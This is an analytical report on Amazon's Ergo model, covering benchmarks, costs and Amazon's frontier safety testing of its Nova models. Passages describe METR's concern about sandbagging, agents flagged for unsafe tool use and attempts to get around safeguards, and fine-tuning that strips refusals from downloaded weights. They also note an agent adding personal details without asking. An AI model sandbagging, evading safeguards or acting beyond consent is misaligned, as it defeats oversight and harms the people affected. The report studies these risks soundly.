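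Ergo is far cheaper than Opus when a computer can check the work at almost no cost, for instance by running a program's tests. That advantage disappears when checking costs about $40 per attempt, which pays for 24 minutes of reading code by an engineer who costs $100 an hour. Above that, Opus is cheaper because it is right more often.

The formula probably makes Ergo look better than it is, because it assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. In practice, a model tends to fail on the hard tasks and may keep failing on them however many times it tries. A sensible customer might give every task to Ergo first and send the failures to Opus. This works well as long as somebody or something can recognise the failures.

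Ergo's speed in practice depends on the job. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, Adam Bien tested it on an agent he had already built, which turns podcast transcripts into titles, links and summaries. He processed the same episode once with Ergo and once with Opus 5.5, and each run took about 3.7 minutes. Ergo wrote 28,156 tokens, which would take only 70 seconds at 400 tokens a second, so most of the time must have been spent on other work, such as checking web links and processing prompts.

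Ergo cost between $0.21 and $0.35 and Opus cost $1.04, which is three to five times as much, compared with ten times in Amazon's test. Ergo's result had 20 verified links and Opus's had 32. Ergo also put a personal topic about the guest into the summary without asking, whereas Opus asked first. Ergo was more careful with the pages it linked to. It opened them and found that one startup's team was joining another company, while Opus worked out the same addresses from the companies' names. Bien found that Ergo handled tools and subagents without errors, but he thought Opus was worth the extra money for this job.

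Each model ran once on one task, so the numbers could easily change on another episode. The comparison is still useful because Bien did not help build either model and the differences he noticed, like asking before including personal details, rarely show up in a benchmark.

### Independent rankings

Artificial Analysis gave Ergo 38 on its Intelligence Index. It had estimated Nova 2 Pro at 14 on a recent version of the index, and if that was the same version, Ergo scored nearly three times as high. KIberblick, citing *The Register*, puts Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47. Lambert, speaking from memory, placed it in the low 40s and noted that it is much bigger than Ergo. By either figure, Ergo was behind Kimi, the best open-weight model, but ahead of Inkling 2 Small, previously the top American one.

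Agent Arena is an index that combines users' experience of agents with the results of millions of sessions. EconoTimes' *Amazon’s Ergo Tops U.S. Open-Weight Agent Rankings at 1,108* (2026) reports that, three days after its release, Ergo ranked first among American open-weight models, fourth among all open-weight models and 32nd overall. If the index, like many rankings, lists several versions of the same model, fewer than 31 separate models were ahead of Ergo.

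Three foreign open-weight models outranked Ergo, which is a reason to be careful with Amazon's claim that Ergo comes first or second in coding. Ergo led Inkling by only four points, 1,108 to 1,104. Inkling has about half as many parameters as Ergo, uses less than a third as many for each token, comes with a standard open-source licence, and is better at general chat.

Agent Arena's results support Amazon more clearly on cost. Ergo's median cost was $0.28 per task, 40% below the previous low among open-weight models, which was $0.47 for the Chinese model MiniMax-M4.

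### The gap in months

Amazon's table includes two older closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both available by June 2026. Ergo beat GPT-5.5 on all twelve tests and Opus 4.8 on eleven, losing the other by 0.3 points. Ergo had therefore overtaken two of the models that led when DeSantis made his admission.

The usual way to measure a lag is to find the first closed model that scored higher. For Ergo, this gives a wide range. Fable 5, which came out in June, was stronger than Opus 4.8 and may already have been better than Ergo, which would make the lag nearly six months. On DeepSWE and AutomationBench-AA, the only closed model above Ergo in Amazon's table is Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on November 9, three weeks before Ergo.

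A better estimate comes from seeing how far Ergo got from the older closed models towards the newer ones:

share = (Ergo's score − best older score) ÷ (best newer score − best older score)

Here the older models are GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and the newer ones are Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

| Test | Best older closed score | Ergo | Best newer closed score | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 69.2 | 74.2 | 75.2 | 83% |
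| AutomationBench-AA | 47.3 | 70.0 | 76.4 | 78% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 20.8 | 46.2 | 65.2 | 57% |
| AI SWE | 55.3 | 65.4 | 85.3 | 34% |
| Ultra Long Horizon | 7.3 | 20.5 | 72.6 | 20% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 9.0 | 21.3 | 70.2 | 20% |
| ProgramBench | 21.7 | 23.5 | 68.8 | 4% |
| FrontierSWE v2 | 31.2 | 31.5 | 69.9 | 1% |

Across all twelve tests, Ergo's median score is 27% of the way from the older models to the newer ones, which are about five months apart. If the frontier had moved steadily over that time, Ergo would be level with the frontier of mid-July, about four and a half months before its release. Leaving out Amazon's three internal tests lowers the median to 20% and adds roughly ten days to the lag.

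This figure is rough. Developers release models in jumps, and counting Fable 5 among the older models would make Ergo's lag longer. The lag also ranges from less than two months on DeepSWE to almost six on FrontierSWE.

Nova 2 Pro was roughly five months to a year behind when it came out, so Ergo did only a little better at launch. The improvement over Amazon's position just before Ergo's release was much larger. By then Nova 2 Pro was about a year and a half behind on science questions, and Ergo cut Amazon's lag to less than half a year.

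Ergo is only a few months behind, but models now improve a great deal in that time. Between June and November, the best score by a closed model on Ultra Long Horizon rose from 7.3 to 72.6. A lag of a few months therefore still matters to a customer who needs an agent to finish such tasks.

### Whether Ergo puts Amazon "in the conversation"

Opinions of Ergo differ mainly because people compare it with different models. Lambert compared it with other American open-weight models and thought it was the best in a while. Mike Gualtieri of the research firm Forrester compared it with the whole market, telling Herrera that Ergo "keeps them in the model game, but it doesn't leapfrog anyone." Lambert and Brand were surprised that Ergo existed, because they had taken the July cuts to mean that Amazon was done building models.

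Ergo leads the American open-weight models in programming and agent work, but it usually scores below Kimi on public tests and falls far behind the best closed models on the hardest tasks. DeSantis conceded that the best closed models are ahead, according to KIberblick.

Jason Anderson, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, told Herrera that Amazon had chosen to compete on cost and efficiency, and had to step backwards before it could go forwards. Some of the companies that install AWS's products for customers were also pleased. Sharan Gurunathan of Presidio, which has a commercial interest because it sells this kind of work, said in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) that the release confirmed the direction of the market and would get more people talking about open-weight models.

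Amazon describes Ergo as "in the mix with the frontier" above a chart of AI SWE scores that shows Ergo at 65.4, GPT-6 Astra at 80.8 and Opus 5.5 at 85.3. It would be fairer to say that Ergo is competitive with the frontier models of the previous summer, which is still respectable for a model that costs $1 per million input tokens.

DeSantis hoped to be "in the conversation about leading models". People who want an open-weight model, particularly an American one, now have to consider Amazon's, which they had no reason to do in June. If "leading" includes the best value for routine programming, he already has a good case that Ergo qualifies. But his admission was about the largest and most demanding workloads. On the tests closest to those, Ergo completes about a fifth of the tasks, while the leader completes about 70%. Ergo's ranking of 32nd also weakens the claim that it is a leading model.

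Amazon intends to release more models. Wood told Fried that Ergo is the first to come off a new "production line". If the next one also takes 11 months, it will arrive in the autumn of 2027, several months after DeSantis's year ends. It could come sooner, since Amazon has already built the line.

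## Safety testing and disclosure at Amazon

In its Frontier Model Safety Framework, published for the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Amazon promised to check every new frontier model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates what AI models can do, gave Amazon feedback on the framework. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists Amazon as one of twelve companies with such a policy.

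### The framework

Amazon tracks three dangers and sets a threshold for each.

| Danger | A model reaches the threshold if it can |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Guide a non-expert well enough to make and use such a weapon reliably |
| Cyberattacks | Enable a moderately skilled person to find new, high-value software vulnerabilities and automate attacks on them |
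| Automated AI research | Replace human researchers and fully automate the development of models that pose severe risks |

For weapons and cyberattacks, a model's help counts only if it goes beyond what people can already get from public research and tools, such as internet search. Researchers call this extra help "uplift" and measure it with a controlled trial in which one group attempts a task with the model and another without it.

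The threshold for AI research is very high. A model that did nearly all of a laboratory's research but still needed a few people would fall below it.

Amazon's procedure has five steps:

1. It tests the model during training and before release to find the most the model can do. The methods are benchmarks, uplift studies and red teaming, in which specialists try to make the model do harm.
2. If the model reaches a threshold, the testers report this to the senior vice president in charge of the model builders, the chief security officer and the company's lawyers.
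3. Amazon adds safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's parameters.
4. It tests whether the safeguards work.
5. Senior leaders decide whether to release the model. If the safeguards aren't good enough, Amazon holds the model back until it has better ones.

DeSantis has been the senior vice president in step 2 since December 2025, and he also wants a leading model by June 2027. No outsider has a veto, and Amazon doesn't define how good a safeguard has to be. The promise covers only public release, so Amazon could keep training a model that had crossed a threshold, or use it internally.

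Amazon said it would publish information about its safety evaluations with each launch and review the framework at least once a year. Its researchers were still citing the February 2025 version in January 2026, and no later version is known.

### Nova Premier

*Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) applied the framework to Amazon's largest model at the time and concluded that it was safe to release. The paper came out in July, more than two months after the model.

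An outside firm, Nemesys Insights, tested Premier on 120 prompts, half about synthetic biology and half about microbiology and ways of delivering organisms. Three experts scored each response. Premier refused 17% of the prompts, partly deflected another 18% and answered the other 78 prompts. The experts had marked 44 of those as questions that a model should definitely not answer. Krishna and colleagues report this as a failure rate of 61%, which implies that about 72 of the 120 prompts had that mark. Premier's direct answers averaged 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness.

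Nemesys concluded that Premier had a capability "necessary but not sufficient" to cross the threshold for biological weapons. This is more worrying than "safe for public release" suggests, because Premier answered three in five of the questions that were most important for it to refuse. The study did not compare how people performed a task with and without the model, as an uplift trial would, and its prompts covered only biology. Krishna and colleagues describe the study as exploratory and promise more rigorous studies of later models.

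Amazon tested Premier's ability to carry out cyberattacks with 40 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program and find hidden text. Premier showed more security knowledge than Nova Pro but solved no more of the challenges. It unpacked a compressed program and found the text inside, but on several cryptographic puzzles it described a correct method without carrying it out. Krishna and colleagues think this probably reflects safety training more than a lack of technical knowledge. In another challenge, Amazon's content filters stopped Premier before it could write the attack.

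If they are right, the test underestimated Premier's abilities. The framework calls for measuring the most a model can do and then testing the safeguards separately, but Amazon left the filters on and measured both at once. METR found the same problem in simulations of AI research and recommended repeating some of them with the safeguards off, to rule out "sandbagging" (performing below one's true ability).

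METR also reviewed Premier's work on six machine-learning tasks and found that every solution was either broken or much worse than the reference solution. One task was to repair a language model with corrupted parameters. Premier worked out from error messages that the model had 13 layers, but the version it submitted crashed.

Amazon then ran 100 simulations in which copies of a model worked together or competed on a research project. Other AI models judged their behaviour and flagged 32.2% of the Premier agents, compared with 17.4% of the Nova Pro agents. Krishna and colleagues attribute the increase to Premier's more complex interactions and report that none of the behaviour crossed a threshold. But the judges were looking for behaviour such as unsafe tool use and attempts to get around safeguards, so the simplest explanation is that the more capable model behaved worse.

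### Nova 2

When Nova 2 Lite launched on December 2, 2025, AWS had a service card for it, a document describing the model's uses and limits. The detailed safety evaluation, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon’s Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026), followed eight weeks later. It didn't cover the more capable Nova 2 Pro, which Amazon was offering only as a preview. Amazon said it would report on other Nova models as they became generally available, so some customers could use Pro before a report was due.

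| Test | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology, multiple choice | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| Hazardous chemistry, multiple choice | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| Correcting errors in laboratory procedures | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| Solving difficult virology laboratory problems | 15% | 30% | 29% |
| Capture-the-flag challenges, unguided | 2.5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| Capture-the-flag challenges, guided | 7.5% | 7.5% | 15% |

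Expert virologists average 22.1% on the virology test, even with internet access. Krishna and colleagues cite this figure to show how hard the test is, but don't mention that two of Amazon's models scored higher than the experts. Answering questions is much easier than growing a virus, so the scores don't put either model over the threshold, but they do make a proper uplift study more important.

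The improvement on the hacking challenges was 7.5 percentage points, not 7.5% as Krishna and colleagues describe it. Without guidance, Nova 2 Lite solved four of the 40 challenges and its predecessors solved one. Most of the gains were on easy challenges.

Nemesys ran a far bigger study this time, with nearly 800 participants, and judged that the model was below the weapons threshold overall. But it found meaningful uplift for radiological weapons, where the model improved the scientific and technical parts of people's attack plans. Amazon responded by strengthening its filters and monitoring more conversations on the subject, which is how the framework should work. The paper doesn't give the size of the uplift, so readers can't judge how close the model came to the threshold.

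Amazon's red team also tried Nova 2 Lite on Hack The Box, a service that provides realistic networks for practising attacks. The testers first let it work alone, then gave it extra information where it had failed, and finally had people work alongside it. They found only a marginal benefit, in attacks on cloud systems. In one passage, Krishna and colleagues define the cyber threshold as enabling a "non-expert" to find and exploit vulnerabilities, whereas the framework refers to a moderately skilled person. A novice needs more help, so a model could cross the framework's threshold without crossing the paper's. However, the paper's conclusion about the red team's results uses the framework's standard.

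Krishna and colleagues write that external reviewers agreed the model was safe for public release. In its published statement, METR says only that it believes Nova 2 Lite doesn't cross the threshold for AI research, and that it based this view mainly on transcripts and scores that Amazon supplied. Neither paper names an outside reviewer for cyberattacks.

### Disclosure about training

Amazon has published less about how it builds its models than about these tests. Stanford CRFM's Foundation Model Transparency Index of December 2025 gives developers a point for each item they disclose in enough detail. Amazon earned four of the 25 points for training data and computing, which make up only part of the index.

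Amazon didn't disclose how much computing it used to train Premier, what its web crawler is called or how much it pays the people who label its data. When Stanford asked for the size of the training dataset, Amazon replied with the amount of text each Nova model can process at once. It named the chips it used for the Nova family (the first Trainium and Nvidia's A100 and H100) but didn't say how many. The amount of computing matters for safety because it gives outsiders a rough idea of how capable a model might be before anyone tests it.

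Amazon has since published a summary of Nova 2 Lite's training data and updated that summary in July 2026. *Nova 2 Lite* (2026), an assessment by the Irish research group AIAL, gave the summary 88% for transparency and 84% for usefulness.

### Ergo

No published tests of Ergo's dangerous capabilities were known as of December 5, 2026, four days after its release. The twelve benchmarks in Amazon's announcement measure how well the model does useful work. Amazon may have done the safety tests, since its framework requires them, and may have reported some results in the model's documentation. Amazon published its papers on Premier and Nova 2 Lite weeks after releasing those models.

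The Nova 2 Lite results can't substitute for the missing Ergo results because Ergo is a much more capable model. The biggest gap is probably the lack of results on cyberattacks, because Amazon built Ergo to write software and work at the command line, and attackers need the same skills.

KIberblick reports that Amazon states in Ergo's acceptable-use policy that it has not designed or tested Ergo for uses the European Union's AI Act classes as high-risk, such as selecting job applicants. Companies that use Ergo for these purposes do so at their own risk.

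A delay in publishing is more serious for an open-weight model. Amazon could respond to the radiological finding about Nova 2 Lite by changing its filters because customers use that model through Amazon's service. As Amazon Science's *Amazon Nova and our commitment to responsible AI* explains, Nova's filters are separate models that check what goes into the main model and what comes out. Someone who downloads a model's parameters can run it without any such filters. Most of the safeguards in the framework are weaker on a downloaded copy:

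| Safeguard | On Amazon's service | On a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Removing dangerous material from the training data | Limits what the model knows | Still helps, but users can train the model on the missing material |
| Training the model to refuse | Users can try to trick the model | Users can also train the refusals away |
| Filtering requests and answers | Amazon runs the filters | Users choose whether to have filters |
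| Fixing problems after release | Amazon can change the model for everyone | Amazon can only offer a new version |

A user can remove refusals by fine-tuning the model on forbidden requests paired with helpful answers. The model then stops refusing, much as Nova 2 Lite lost general knowledge when AWS trained it only on customer reviews. Ergo's size makes this expensive, but one person can do it and share the result with everyone else. By December 2, the day after the release, KIberblick had already found versions of Ergo on Hugging Face whose makers had bypassed its safeguards. Using them breaks the licence, but that is unlikely to deter someone planning a crime.

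Amazon also can't recall downloaded copies of Ergo, whereas Anthropic could shut Fable 5 down. US officials worried in June 2026 that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find software vulnerabilities, according to Arab News' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (2026).

The framework's security rules exist partly because someone who stole a model's parameters could remove its safeguards. With Ergo, Amazon makes the parameters available to everyone. This is consistent with the framework if Ergo is below all three thresholds, since Amazon requires the extra protection only above them. The safety of the release therefore depends almost entirely on the capability tests being right and on Amazon having run them without filters.

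### The case for openness

The main argument for releasing Ergo is that it probably adds little to what criminals could already do. Anyone who wanted a capable model without safeguards could already download Kimi K3.1 Pro for free, and it usually scores higher than Ergo on public benchmarks. But those benchmarks don't cover biology or hacking, so Ergo could still be more dangerous than Kimi in one of those areas.

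Amazon applies similar reasoning in its thresholds, which count only help beyond what existing public tools provide. Amazon doesn't say whether those tools include other companies' open models. If they do, each new release raises the baseline for judging the next one. Developers could then reach a very dangerous free model through a series of small steps, none of which crossed a threshold.

Open weights also have safety benefits because they give customers control. For example, a hospital can keep confidential records on its own machines, and defenders can adapt Ergo to look for vulnerabilities in their own software.

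Outside researchers can also test Ergo more thoroughly than they could Nova. METR had to judge Nova 2 Lite mainly from material Amazon gave it, but any laboratory with the right hardware can download Ergo, remove its safeguards and measure the most it can do. METR asked for this kind of test on Premier. The results would come too late to affect Ergo's release, but they could help Amazon decide whether to publish the parameters of its next model.
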